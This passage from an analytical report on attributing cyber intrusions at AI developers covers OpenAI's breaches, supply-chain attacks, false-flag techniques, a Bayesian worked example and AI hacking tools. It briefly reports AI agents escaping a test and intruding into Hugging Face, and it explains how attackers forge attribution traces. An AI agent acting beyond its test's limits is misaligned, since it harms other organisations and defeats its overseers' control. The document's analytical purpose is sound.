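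Nationality is also poor evidence of whom an insider works for. Suppose a developer employs 200 citizens of a rival state and one of them secretly works for its government. A security team that suspects all 200 will be wrong about 199 and will miss any agent with a different passport. Evidence of payments or instructions would identify the actual agent.

Those 199 people may lose projects, promotions or jobs because of where they were born. The developer's security may also suffer, because employees whom a foreign official has approached or threatened are often the only ones who can report it, and they are less likely to do so if they expect to become suspects as a result.

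An insider's nationality can also affect which explanations investigators test. ByteDance's account of its intern is easy to believe partly because nothing about him suggested that he worked for a foreign government. If a Chinese intern at an American developer had altered training code after a dispute over computing resources, many people would have suspected the Chinese government before anyone had asked his colleagues about the dispute.

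## OpenAI, 2023 and 2026: breaches treated as private or criminal

Early in 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum at OpenAI and read employees' discussions of the company's technology. OpenAI concluded that the hacker was a private individual and told neither the FBI nor the public. In spring 2026 malicious code reached the company twice, both times inside free software that many other organisations also used. Security firms linked one incident to North Korean state hackers and the other to the criminal group TeamPCP.

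In Solar Sunrise and the ChatGPT outage, some people suspected a state, and investigators later blamed a few young men. The opposite mistake is to treat a state's intrusion as the work of an individual or a gang, or to stop investigating before anyone has identified the intruder. This mistake can last longer, because a wrongly accused government will object and demand evidence, but nobody has much reason to argue when a company blames an unnamed individual. Public evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI made this mistake in 2023.

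### The forum breach

The hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technologies from the forum but did not get into the systems where the company builds and keeps its models, according to *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024). ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that the hacker apparently did not obtain training data, algorithms, results or customer data. The two accounts are compatible if "algorithms" means code. Engineers can explain a method in a forum post without including code, so a competitor or a state might still have learned something useful.

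OpenAI executives told staff about the breach at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. The public learned of it in July 2024 from a *New York Times* report. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the incident, according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*.

OpenAI did not tell the public about the breach because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. It did not tell law enforcement because executives believed that the hacker had no ties to a foreign government. That belief is an attribution, and OpenAI has never published its basis. Outsiders do not know how the hacker got in, who investigated, or how confident the executives were, so they cannot confirm or refute the attribution.

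It may well be correct. Hobbyists have broken into more heavily guarded places than a company forum, and the hacker may have contacted OpenAI or left a name. The published accounts mention no ransom demand and no leak of the posts, which is a little surprising if the hacker wanted money or attention. But someone who was merely curious could have read the posts and kept quiet, so this is weak evidence of a spy.

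The decision not to call the FBI is harder to defend, because OpenAI based it on the conclusion that the hacker was a private individual, and asking the FBI was one of the checks most likely to show that this was wrong. The bureau might have compared the internet addresses and accounts in OpenAI's logs with those from foreign operations it already knew about. It might have found nothing, and even a match could have been misleading, since Turla's victims had real Iranian and Pakistani traces on their machines.

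Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a technical program manager at OpenAI, responded to the breach with a memo to the board about the company's security, according to Fortune (2024). He thought the breach had implications for national security. His concern applied even if the executives were right that the hacker was a private individual, because a capable intelligence service could probably read the forum too, and might already have been doing so. OpenAI later dismissed him, for reasons that he and the company dispute. Neither his memo nor his dismissal is evidence about who the hacker was.

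### Axios and the signing certificate

In a supply-chain compromise, an attacker puts malicious code into software that other organisations trust. The code reaches them through an ordinary download or update, so the attacker does not have to break into each one separately.

Axios is a free library that programmers use to send requests over the web. On 31 March 2026 an attacker took over a maintainer's account on npm, the main public store of JavaScript packages, and published two malicious versions of Axios. Both left the Axios code unchanged but added a package called "plain-crypto-js", whose name imitates a genuine encryption library. Axios never used this package, which was there only to run during installation and download a backdoor for Windows, macOS or Linux. It then tried to delete its installer and put a clean description file in its place, so that anyone who looked later would see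 little wrong.

The malicious versions were available for about three hours. In that time, an automated process that OpenAI used to sign its Mac applications downloaded and ran one. The process had access to a signing certificate, which lets a Mac check that a program comes from OpenAI. A thief with the certificate could have made a fake ChatGPT application look genuine.

OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that the attacker probably did not get the certificate, partly because of the order in which the process ran its steps. The company replaced it anyway and asked Mac users to update their applications by 8 May. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, compromised its intellectual property or altered its software. It also admitted misconfiguring the process, which had no minimum age for new packages. A one-day wait would probably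 have kept the malicious version out.

OpenAI did not name an attacker in its 10 April notice or mention reporting the incident to the authorities. Several security firms had already blamed North Korea.

### The evidence against North Korea

Google published its attribution on the day of the attack. In *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*, Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026) identified the attacker as UNC1069, a group linked to North Korea and motivated mainly by money, partly because they recognised the backdoor as a new version of one the group had used before. Both versions contacted their control servers in the same way, saved files in the same places, and sent the server the same unusual identifying text, which imitated a long-obsolete version of Internet Explorer. Google also found that someone had connected to the control server through the same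 commercial VPN exit that UNC1069 had used in the past.

Microsoft (2026) attributed the attack to Sapphire Sleet, its name for what it considers a North Korean state group, after linking the control server and the npm account behind "plain-crypto-js" to the group's infrastructure. In June Microsoft (2026) blamed the same group for another npm compromise, this time with high confidence, and repeated its attribution of the Axios attack. Sophos' *Axios npm package compromised to deploy malware* also reports links to a North Korean state-sponsored group, including malware that only this group was known to use.

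CrowdStrike was more cautious. In *STARDUST CHOLLIMA likely compromises Axios npm package*, it attributed the compromise to Stardust Chollima, a North Korean group, with moderate confidence. The control server had the same technical fingerprint as two other servers. CrowdStrike had seen Stardust Chollima use one of them in December 2025, but a different North Korean group, Famous Chollima, had used the other in May 2025. Google lists the server Famous Chollima used as suspected UNC1069 infrastructure. CrowdStrike thought Famous Chollima was a less likely culprit because its malware is usually cruder. CrowdStrike's doubt was therefore mainly about which North Korean group was responsible, though a reader who saw only "moderate confidence" could easily think the firm doubted that North Korea was responsible.

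The firms' agreement is impressive, although their evidence partly overlapped. They all examined the same attack, malware and control server. Each firm added its own record of earlier operations, but most of those records are not public.

A false flag is also worth considering, because the makers of Olympic Destroyer copied a Rich header from BlueNoroff, one of the names Microsoft lists for activity that overlaps with Sapphire Sleet's. But a forger of the Axios attack would also have had to imitate the group's servers, accounts and VPN use, and none of the four firms reported signs of forgery. North Korean responsibility is the best-supported explanation, although no court has tested it.

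State hackers thus very probably ran code inside a sensitive process at OpenAI, but they may not have been targeting the company specifically. Axios had more than 70 million downloads a week, CrowdStrike found the intended targets unclear, and both Google and Microsoft describe the group as chiefly interested in money. A government told only that "North Korea hacked OpenAI" might assume that the hackers were after OpenAI's research, but there is no public evidence of that.

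### TanStack and TeamPCP

On 13 May OpenAI disclosed a second compromise. Attackers had poisoned packages from TanStack, a popular set of tools for building web applications, and the malware had infected two OpenAI employees' computers. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the malware used the employees' access to enter some of the company's internal code repositories and copied a limited number of credentials. These repositories contained signing certificates for all OpenAI's applications, so the company had to replace its certificates again. After the Axios incident, OpenAI had begun installing protections that would have stopped the download, but it had not yet installed them on these two computers.

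The notice ties the malware to a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud but does not name a group. Google's March report describes TeamPCP as the source of earlier attacks on other software, but it predates the TanStack compromise and so cannot establish who was responsible for it. UltraViolet Cyber, a security company, identified the TanStack malware as a variant of a worm that first appeared under TeamPCP's name in late April. According to The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026), the group also claimed the TanStack packages among its victims.

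The malware supports that claim, but the same code would be much weaker evidence in a later attack. TeamPCP made its worm freely available and, with the operators of a cybercrime forum, offered $1,000 in cryptocurrency in a contest to compromise open-source packages with it. From then on, anyone, including an intelligence service, could use the worm and look like TeamPCP or one of its imitators.

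Press reports had already misattributed a related worm, the original Shai-Hulud, which compromised more than 180 npm packages in September 2025. Many credited it to TeamPCP, but Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security firm Aikido, said there was no indication of this. According to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026), he said TeamPCP had cloned the worm and that "we may never know" who made the original. Its maker is still unknown, and nothing public suggests that a state was responsible.

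The Axios compromise, a North Korean operation, could also have been mistaken for ordinary crime. TeamPCP had poisoned several popular open-source tools earlier in March, and an analyst in a hurry might have attributed the Axios compromise to the same group. Datadog Security Labs compared the attackers' methods and concluded with "reasonable confidence" that the campaigns were unrelated.

On 26 August Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, whom they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP. Both were based in Perth and face 14 charges between them, according to Martin (2026), *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*. Perth shares Shanghai's time zone, so the group's working hours alone could have suggested that it operated from China.

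The TanStack project had called the attack sophisticated, and OpenAI later used the same word for the recorder in its conference room. Eriksen considered TeamPCP "not especially sophisticated" but quick to use techniques that others had published. A victim that has just been breached is probably not the best judge of the attacker's skill.

### How a state can be missed

North Korea's hackers make it difficult to sort intrusions into spying and crime. They usually aim to steal cryptocurrency, so an investigator who infers the culprit from the motive will suspect criminals. The theft is a crime, but the investigator would miss the government that benefits from it. Sophos says the group it blamed for the Axios attack raises money for the regime.

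A state can also become involved after criminals have carried out the theft. Australian police estimate that TeamPCP's campaign hit more than 1,000 organisations and stole over 500,000 credentials, and Google had warned in March that stolen passwords and keys could lead to further break-ins. TeamPCP also offered to sell about five gigabytes of internal source code from Mistral AI, a French AI developer, for $25,000. An intelligence service could easily have paid that through an intermediary. Investigators could then correctly attribute the theft to the criminals and stop there, without learning who had the code.

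OpenAI found no sign that anyone had misused the credentials taken in the TanStack compromise or returned to steal more. That is reassuring, although a careful buyer might wait before using them. Replacing the credentials makes the old ones useless but does not show who received them.

A state can also use criminal malware to reach its victims, as Turla did with Amadey, although no comparable case at an AI developer is public. A security team that finds such malware on an engineer's computer would be wise to check what happened after the infection before closing the case.

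### The company's logs and the government's intelligence

In 2023 OpenAI could tell from the forum's logs which account the hacker had used, which posts the hacker had opened and perhaps where the connection came from. But it had no way to read a foreign ministry's messages or ask an informant whether someone abroad was passing around descriptions of its models. An intelligence agency might have been able to do both. Without the logs, though, the agency would not have known what to look for, and if it had found such a description, it could not have told whether it came from the forum, an employee or a published paper. The officials who investigated Moonlight Maze attributed it to a sponsor because they could combine evidence from logs with intelligence.

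Security firms partly fill the gap because they see many victims at once. Google took less than a day to blame North Korea for the Axios attack, and it used no government intelligence in its published case. But that attack left the same traces on computers worldwide. The 2023 hacker had one known victim, and no outside firm is known to have compared that break-in with others.

The TeamPCP investigation shows how much private researchers and police can do together. It began in April 2026, after several security companies told the Australian police about the group. According to 24tv.ua's *Таємний агент Google викрив масштабну хакерську мережу, проникнувши у їхні ряди*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Ars Technica, a Google analyst using a false identity had spent months winning a hacker's trust and got into the group's private chat. Google's Austin Larsen found a leading member's email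 address in data leaked from a forum, and then found his PayPal profile. Otto (2026), in *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged*, adds that private researchers traced one suspect through leaked passwords and a ten-year-old gaming profile. In *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (2026), the journalist Brian Krebs writes that he had learned the younger suspect's identity in June.

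Private investigators could therefore find a name, but only the police could search the men's homes, seize their devices and order one of them to hand over his passwords. Those devices may show whether anyone was paying the men to attack particular targets. A disciplined state team would be less likely to use an old gaming account or let a stranger into its chat, so the government's own intelligence would matter more in such a case.

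Delay makes this cooperation harder because companies delete old logs, and an agency may learn only years later that a foreign service has a particular document. Investigators could still compare OpenAI's 2023 logs with newer evidence if the company kept them. Otherwise, even someone with access to all the classified files may be unable to check the company's belief about the hacker.

### What a developer has to report

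The main legal duties to report a breach depend more on what the intruder took and what harm followed than on who the intruder was. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation generally gives a company 72 hours to tell a regulator about a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. American states also have notification laws for personal data. These laws do little to alert governments when technical secrets are stolen.

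A 2023 US Securities and Exchange Commission rule gives listed companies four business days to disclose a cyber incident after deciding it is material, meaning important to investors. OpenAI was not listed at the time of the forum breach. A developer that sells shares to the public, as Anthropic has applied to do, would have to consider the rule even if it lost only trade secrets.

California's law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, requires AI developers to report certain "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. But unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. A repeat of the 2023 breach, in which the hacker apparently never reached the weights, would not meet that test. Government customers may impose stricter duties by contract.

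A developer can also report an intrusion voluntarily. Hugging Face went to law enforcement in July 2026 before it knew who had broken in, so it did not first have to decide whether the intruder was a matter for the government.

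## How the cases compare, and what exposes a wrong attribution

In most of these cases, the first suspect was the wrong one, or nobody has been able to confirm the suspicion. "Open" in the last column means the question is still unsettled.

| Case | First suspect | Responsible, as far as is known | What misled | What corrected it | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympic Destroyer, 2018 | North Korea, with China and Russia also under suspicion | Russia's GRU, according to the US and Britain | A forged header and other likenesses to known malware | The header did not fit its program | 27 days from attack to proof of forgery |
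| Turla and the Iranian tools, 2017–19 | Turla, as owner of the tools | An Iranian group very likely made them, and Turla stole them | The tools lay beside Turla's own malware | Victims with no other sign of Turla | Almost 2 years |
| Turla and the Pakistani servers, 2022–24 | None published, but the traces pointed to Pakistan | Turla, alongside the Pakistani group | Genuine Pakistani malware and servers | Traffic between the attackers' machines | About 2 years from first access |
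| Solar Sunrise, 1998 | Iraq | Two Californian schoolboys and an Israeli teenager | A Gulf internet provider and the timing | Tracing, a wiretap and confessions | 22 days to the boys, 43 to their mentor |
| Illinois water pump, 2011 | A Russian hacker | Nobody: the pump apparently wore out | A login from Russia | Interviews, logs and an inspection | 13 days |
| ChatGPT outage, 2023 | Russia, in press reports | Two Sudanese brothers, charged but not tried | The group's allies and public image | Private messages and seized servers | 11 months |
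| DeepSeek floods, 2025 | The US, in Chinese state media | Unknown | American addresses | Nothing yet | Open |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | An unidentified attacker using AI agents | OpenAI's agents, during a test | The assumption that a person had sent them | Matching records at both companies | 5 days from disclosure |
| ByteDance, 2024 | An intern with a grievance | The intern, according to ByteDance | Nothing known | Nothing yet | First answer stands |
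| Google trade secrets, 2022–26 | An engineer serving China's government | The same engineer, for commercial gain | His later praise for Chinese policy | A judge's attention to the dates | Almost 7 months from the verdict |
| Recorder at OpenAI, 2026 | A Saudi engineer, perhaps for his government | He awaits trial, with no sponsor established | His Saudi contacts, if he acted alone | Nothing yet | Open |
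| OpenAI forum, 2023 | A private individual, in OpenAI's view | Unknown | Unknown | Nothing yet | Open |
| Axios and TanStack packages, 2026 | North Korean hackers for Axios, TeamPCP for TanStack | Probably the same groups | Nothing known | Nothing | First answers stand |

Turla's use of other groups' systems took about two years to come out, much longer than the deliberate forgery in the Olympic case. Kaspersky exposed that forged header in 27 days. Officials needed almost as long to rule out Iraq in Solar Sunrise, where nobody had forged anything.

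These cases are a biased sample, however, because they are public only because somebody explained them or a reporter heard about them. A forgery that fooled everyone would appear in a table like this under the wrong culprit's name, so the table can't be used to estimate how often attributions are wrong.

### Four sources of error

Forged traces have to fit the rest of the attack. According to The Cipher Brief's *How Spy Agency Hackers Pose as Anybody*, a successful false flag cannot rely on a single bogus lead. But every lead the forger adds is another that may not fit. *Wave your false flags! Deception tactics muddying attribution in targeted attacks* (Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade, 2016) describes an attacker, TigerMilk, who signed malware aimed at Peruvian institutions with the same stolen certificate that Stuxnet's makers had used. The certificate had expired years earlier, so it could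 not help the malware get past security checks. The only purpose the two researchers could imagine was to make investigators blame Stuxnet's makers.

**Borrowed systems**, like those Turla used, contain no such mismatch. An investigator who tests them for forgery will find none and may become more confident in the wrong attribution.

When evidence is missing, people can rely on **political context** to decide who was responsible. A Gulf internet provider, a login from Russia, some posts in Russian and a list of American addresses all had ordinary explanations, but in each case current events made a particular culprit seem plausible. Such errors can be easy to correct, as in Illinois, but people who already have a convincing explanation have little reason to check it.

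**Missing evidence** can leave a wrong attribution uncorrected indefinitely. The evidence in the forum case is unpublished, and the RapperBot logs were wiped. In such cases, people can easily mistake a lack of evidence against a state for evidence that no state was involved.

The DeepSeek attack combined three of these problems: the attackers used other people's machines, the rivalry between the United States and China suggested a culprit, and the records that might have corrected the suspicion were gone.

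### What it costs to fake a trace

Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade, who both worked at Kaspersky, reviewed the traces that investigators rely on and showed how attackers had manipulated them. Their examples suggest a rough order from easiest to hardest to fake, starting with words in a file and ending with intercepted conversations, though they did not rank the traces this way themselves.

Language strings, the words a programmer leaves in the code, are very easy to fake. Cloud Atlas, a group that spied mainly on Russian targets, had Arabic words in its BlackBerry malware and Hindi characters in its Android malware. The BlackBerry version also contained the phrase "God_Save_The_Queen". Researchers could not tell whether the group had planted these strings or copied code from several sources. Timestamps are also unreliable. Kaspersky's *Threat actors master ‘False Flags’ tactics to deceive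 victims and security teams* (2016) calls them "incredibly easy to alter".

Internet addresses are a little harder to fake, because the attacker needs a machine in the right place. Cloud Atlas appeared to be working mainly from South Korea until researchers found that most of the addresses belonged to hijacked home routers.

How hard it is to fake code depends on what the forger copies. Anyone can get public tools. A rare piece of malware is harder to get, but the forger may need only one working copy. In November 2012, Turla realised that a European victim's security team was about to find it. It installed Quarian, a little-known Chinese program that contacted servers in Beijing, and then removed its own malware. The security team spent many hours investigating a Chinese group.

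Imitating the structure of a large private program is much harder. The makers of Duqu 2.0, a successor to Duqu, put the phrase "ugly.gorilla" in one component. It was the nickname of a Chinese officer whom the United States had indicted. But parts of the program were built so much like the original Duqu that the officer's unit would have needed Duqu's source code to write them. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade called the idea that his unit was responsible "patently ridiculous", but thought the phrase might still have fooled a security team that only searched for it on Google.

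Infrastructure history is even harder to fake, because a forger must either have prepared the deception years earlier or take over a server with the right history, as Turla did. In Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade's view, reused servers are often the most telling sign that a known attacker has returned. But a server that a group has controlled for years is much better evidence than another address in the same block, because the hosting company's other customers may use addresses in that block too.

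To fake intercepted communications, a forger would have to guess which channels an intelligence agency was monitoring and stage believable conversations on them, perhaps for months. That makes intercepts the hardest of these traces to forge, but they can still mislead. Captured traffic may come from a hijacked machine that somebody else is using as a relay. Even if investigators catch a government hacker in the act, they still need to find out who gave him the task.

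The choice of targets is also fairly hard to fake, since attackers have to go after what they want. But it identifies a culprit only if the targets have something in common. The victims of the group Wild Neutron included law firms, Bitcoin businesses, and property and healthcare companies in more than 11 countries. Researchers concluded it might be a mercenary group working for several customers.

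A trace can become easier to forge over time. Securelist's *Wave your false flags!*, which summarizes the paper, warns that attackers also read security reports and learn from them. Published descriptions of Bluenoroff's malware, for example, would have made it easier to imitate. Still, careless attackers often leave genuine traces of the kinds that are easy to forge, so a language string is a reasonable starting point for an investigation but a weak basis for its conclusion.

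### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an AI developer finds malware in its network that matches a rival state's known malware. Investigators start with five possible culprits and estimate how likely each one is before considering the malware. They then estimate how likely such a match would be if each culprit were responsible. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Possible culprit | Probability before the match | Chance of a match if responsible | Probability after the match | Probability after a further, independent trace |
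|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Rival state | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Insider | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Under 0.01 |
| Third party posing as the rival | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Stray AI agent | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Under 0.01 |

A third party posing as the rival is slightly more likely to leave a match than the rival itself, because the impostor wants investigators to find the match and the rival might have switched to new malware.

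Investigators use Bayes' rule, multiplying each possible culprit's starting probability by the chance of a match. For the rival, this gives 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.100. The five results add up to 0.149, so the rival's new probability is 0.100 / 0.149, or about 0.67. If the investigators had not considered forgery, they would have left out the impostor. The total would then have been 0.119, and the rival's probability about 0.84.

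This difference matters because a government might retaliate. Tim Maurer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told The Cipher Brief (2017) that a victim who retaliates after a false flag will hit whomever the attacker impersonated. In this example, the chance that an impostor is responsible is about one in five, and the calculation that ignores forgery leaves that chance out.

Now suppose investigators find a second trace that is independent of the malware and hard to forge, such as a connection to a server that the rival's hackers have controlled for years. They put the chance of finding it at 0.40 if the rival is responsible and 0.05 if any other culprit is. The probability that the rival is responsible rises to about 0.94.

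A second trace that the impostor could copy just as easily would help much less. If the chance of finding it were 0.40 for both the rival and the impostor, and 0.05 for the others, the rival's probability would rise only to about 0.76. More traces of this kind could not raise it above 0.77, because they don't distinguish the rival from someone imitating it. A long list of matching file names and language strings may therefore be much weaker evidence than it appears.

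Political tension can affect an attribution as much as ignoring forgery can. If investigators doubled the rival's starting probability to 0.40 because of a crisis, and reduced the others in proportion, the malware match alone would raise the rival's probability to about 0.84, even though the evidence in the network hadn't changed.

Investigators seldom have figures like these, and the starting probability of an impostor is especially hard to estimate. The example can still show which guesses affect the answer most. It also addresses only who broke in, so 0.94 is not the probability that the rival was planning sabotage.

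### How AI changes the odds

In 2026 ARTEX, a program that tests networks by directing AI models to find and exploit flaws, spread so widely that finding it in a network was very weak evidence of who had used it. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), its developer released it for free in July, and attackers were using it by August. The developer withdrew it on 8 October, but copies kept circulating. In early November researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet.

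Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), published on 25 November, names six groups that have abused the tool, including Chinese and North Korean state groups and Storm-3358. Earlier that month, Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) had described Storm-3358 as financially motivated. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* adds a South Korean gang, whose seven alleged members are accused of attacking more than 90 organisations.

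Suppose criminals also used the matching tool in the invented example, so that the chance of finding it after a criminal intrusion was 0.30 instead of 0.03. The probability that the rival was responsible would fall from 0.67 to about 0.34, and a criminal would become the leading suspect at about 0.55.

Attackers shared tools long before ARTEX. The Cipher Brief noted that the destructive WannaCry and NotPetya campaigns both used the leaked American tool EternalBlue, although investigators attributed WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to Russia. But EternalBlue only exploited a particular flaw, while ARTEX turns a goal written in ordinary language into commands with little further human involvement. If the software chooses the steps, unrelated attackers may appear to have the same tradecraft, and investigators can no longer rely on some of the habits that used to distinguish one attacker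 from another.

Investigators could still infer something about the attacker who used ARTEX and Anthropic's Claude Code against South Korean banks, exposing the personal data of about 67,000 people. Phillips (2026) reports in *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies* that CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money. CrowdStrike based this on ARTEX's Chinese origin and on prompts written in Chinese.

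The tool's origin is very weak evidence, because anyone could download it. The language of the prompts is better evidence, since people usually give instructions in a language they know, but translation software could also have produced them. CrowdStrike did not attribute the attack to a named group. Saying that the thief speaks Chinese is a much narrower claim than saying that China was behind the attack.

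The scale of an intrusion is also becoming weaker evidence that a state was behind it. CrowdStrike thought the suspect in the bank attacks was probably a 26-year-old in China. The FBI warns that ARTEX lets people with little technical skill attack many targets at once, and that some intruders have gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. An intruder who finishes in an afternoon gives investigators much less behaviour to study than the intruders in Solar Sunrise, whom an internet provider in California watched for six weeks.

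Language models could also make deliberate imitation easier. A model can write convincing text in many languages, and it could rewrite a program to resemble a published sample of another group's code. This would mostly help with traces that were already fairly easy to fake, since a model cannot give a new server a five-year history or create payment records at a bank.

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet, who are associated with Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, consider a scenario in which AI makes confident attribution impossible. They argue that a threat of retaliation works only if an attacker expects to be caught. A government that launched a nuclear missile could expect satellites to detect it, but AI might produce cyber attacks that are very hard to trace, or disinformation that hides the attacker. They give no example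 of this happening. The cases so far support a less drastic conclusion, since investigators often identified attackers through seized devices, private messages and payment records, which better malware does not remove.

AI also speeds up investigations, as it did at Hugging Face. Rani and colleagues point out that slow manual analysis delays the response to an ongoing attack. Faster comparison with old malware would have helped in the Olympic case, but it would have found the copied header as quickly as the genuine similarities, and someone would still have had to check whether the header belonged there.

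Attackers who use AI can also leave new kinds of evidence. ARTEX has no model of its own and must connect to one, often through an outside company. That company may have the attacker's prompts, account details and payment records, which are much harder to fake than a string in a file. An agent's written reasoning can also reveal its motive, as it did in the Hugging Face case. But an attacker can run an open model on their own machines or choose a provider that will not help foreign investigators. The FBI found that DeepSeek's models were the most common on the attacker-controlled ARTEX systems researchers had examined.

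Lohn (2025) concluded in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that cyber conflict has too many aspects for AI simply to favour attackers or defenders. The same is probably true of attribution. AI makes the evidence in a victim's own network less informative, but some of the best new evidence is in AI companies' records, so an investigator's success may depend more on whether those companies cooperate.

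### Checks before naming a culprit

Investigators can start by listing several explanations and the evidence they would expect to find under each. At an AI developer, the list should include an ordinary fault, an authorised person behaving unusually, and an AI agent, the developer's own or another company's, that has escaped from a test. Investigators should look for evidence against each explanation. If two explanations predict the same trace, finding it does not help to choose between them.

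Ruling out a suspect is useful even if the culprit remains unknown. Rascagnères and Mercer (2018), two researchers at Cisco Talos, reflected this in the title of their paper, *Who wasn't responsible for Olympic Destroyer*. They had only moderate confidence that the malware they examined was used in the attack. Investigators hurrying to find out who wrote the malware can easily skip the question of whether it was the malware used.

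Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade thought too few security analysts had training in conventional intelligence analysis, which teaches people to weigh competing explanations and control their enthusiasm for a favourite. They wanted analysts to say plainly when something was a hunch. The same discipline applies to suspected false flags. They suggested that Russia's Sofacy group might be behind the Yemen Cyber Army, which many of their colleagues considered an Iranian front. Their evidence was some overlapping internet services and a possible Russian motive, and they acknowledged that they had no solid proof.

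Independent traces usually have to come from different organisations. A computer security company may see only the malware, while an internet provider sees only the network traffic. Microsoft and Lumen uncovered Turla's use of the Pakistani servers by combining the two kinds of evidence. AI developers could agree in advance whom to call at other developers, cloud companies and model providers after an intrusion, so that they compare evidence sooner than OpenAI and Hugging Face did.

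Investigators should also check whether their sources are independent. If three companies repeat one company's finding, or all examine the same forged file, their reports count as one piece of evidence.

Publishing the evidence lets outsiders find mistakes. The think tank ORF America has urged governments to give clear evidence and reasons when they attribute cyber operations. Technical detail alone may not be enough. The law review article *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* discusses the FBI and Department of Homeland Security's December 2016 report on Russian hacking, which included malware samples and described the hackers' methods but offered little forensic evidence to confirm that Russia had hacked the Democratic National Committee.

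Disclosure can help attackers, who learn which traces to avoid or copy and may replace their tools. Security firms also keep details for paying customers. One compromise is to publish the evidence readers need to check the main claim, as Kaspersky did with the hashes of the two Olympic files, and withhold methods for tracking the group in future.

### An attribution body without governments

Outside reviewers are most useful if neither the victim nor the accuser can choose them after the event. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, proposed a permanent international organisation that would investigate major cyber attacks, publish its findings and evidence, and leave any punishment to others. The study reviewed well-known attacks and found that investigators had no standard method and no common scale of confidence.

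The proposed international nonprofit for cyber-attribution would be made up of companies and other non-state bodies, with no formal representation for governments. Davis and colleagues argued that officials often accuse other states for political reasons and then withhold the evidence because it would reveal secret sources. Davis also told CyberScoop, in *International nonprofit would ease work of cyber-attribution*, that including governments would have been too difficult politically.

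Leaving out governments would not remove every conflict of interest. Microsoft, which publishes attributions and sells security products, paid for the study. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but the organisation would need rules for cases where a member was the victim, a suspect or a competitor of either. The Hugging Face intrusion would have tested those rules, since the victim and the company responsible both belong to the AI industry. The study deals with funding only briefly.

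The more serious objection is that some of the best evidence is secret. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade compared intelligence agencies to Cassandra, the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed, because the agencies may know who carried out an attack but cannot prove it publicly. Davis and colleagues accept that their organisation could not reach a confident answer in some cases without government intelligence. They reply that private investigators have solved many cases without it, and that an answer with published evidence may persuade people who would not trust a government.

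The cases in the table suggest where such an organisation could help. It could have checked the Olympic header, and it might have found Turla on the Pakistani servers if a telecoms company had shared its records. It could not have ordered the wiretap in Solar Sunrise or seized the servers used against ChatGPT. It could have investigated the forum breach only if OpenAI had told it about the intrusion and handed over the logs.

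Eichensehr (2020), a law professor, supports an international body as an addition to the present system but not a replacement for it. She argues that attribution by many governments, companies and researchers is more likely to strengthen defences, deter attacks and avoid conflict. In *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution*, she observes that attributions from outside government are often faster and more detailed, and that a new institution would take a long time to set up. The Olympic case supports her view, because Kaspersky published its proof of the forgery more than two years before the indictment. Competing investigators can also correct one another, whereas a single official body might be slow to correct itself.

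Reviewers with security clearances could examine secret evidence and publish only their judgement of how well it supports the accusation. This might reassure the accuser's public and allies. The accused government would have little reason to accept the judgement, because the accuser would have chosen who received clearance and which files they saw.

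## From a wrong culprit to the belief that a rival is preparing sabotage

A wrong attribution is most dangerous when a government uses it to predict what a rival will do next. Officials who blame the wrong state for an intrusion at an AI developer might conclude that this state is about to sabotage their country's AI projects, and decide to strike first. They would have to make several mistakes in a row. Most have happened somewhere, but nobody has documented a government making all of them after such an intrusion.

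### Five judgements on the way to a response

Suppose American investigators find an intruder at a leading developer and suspect China. To justify an attack on Chinese AI projects as self-protection, the US government would first have to make five judgements.

| Judgement | Evidence it needs | Where it went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Someone broke in | Logs of unauthorised access, and checks for an ordinary fault | Illinois, 2011: the login was authorised and the pump had apparently worn out |
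| The rival was responsible | Independent traces that are hard to fake | Solar Sunrise, 1998: a Gulf internet provider suggested Iraq |
| The intruder was pre-positioning | Destructive tools, or access that is useless for spying | Solar Sunrise again: a briefing described teenagers' break-ins as a sign of preparation for a coordinated attack |
| Sabotage is near | Orders, a deadline, or malware set to run on a certain date | No known case at an AI developer |
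| A response is worth its cost | Estimates of the damage, the chance of preventing it and the rival's reaction | Gulf of Tonkin, 1964: the United States escalated after an attack that probably never happened |

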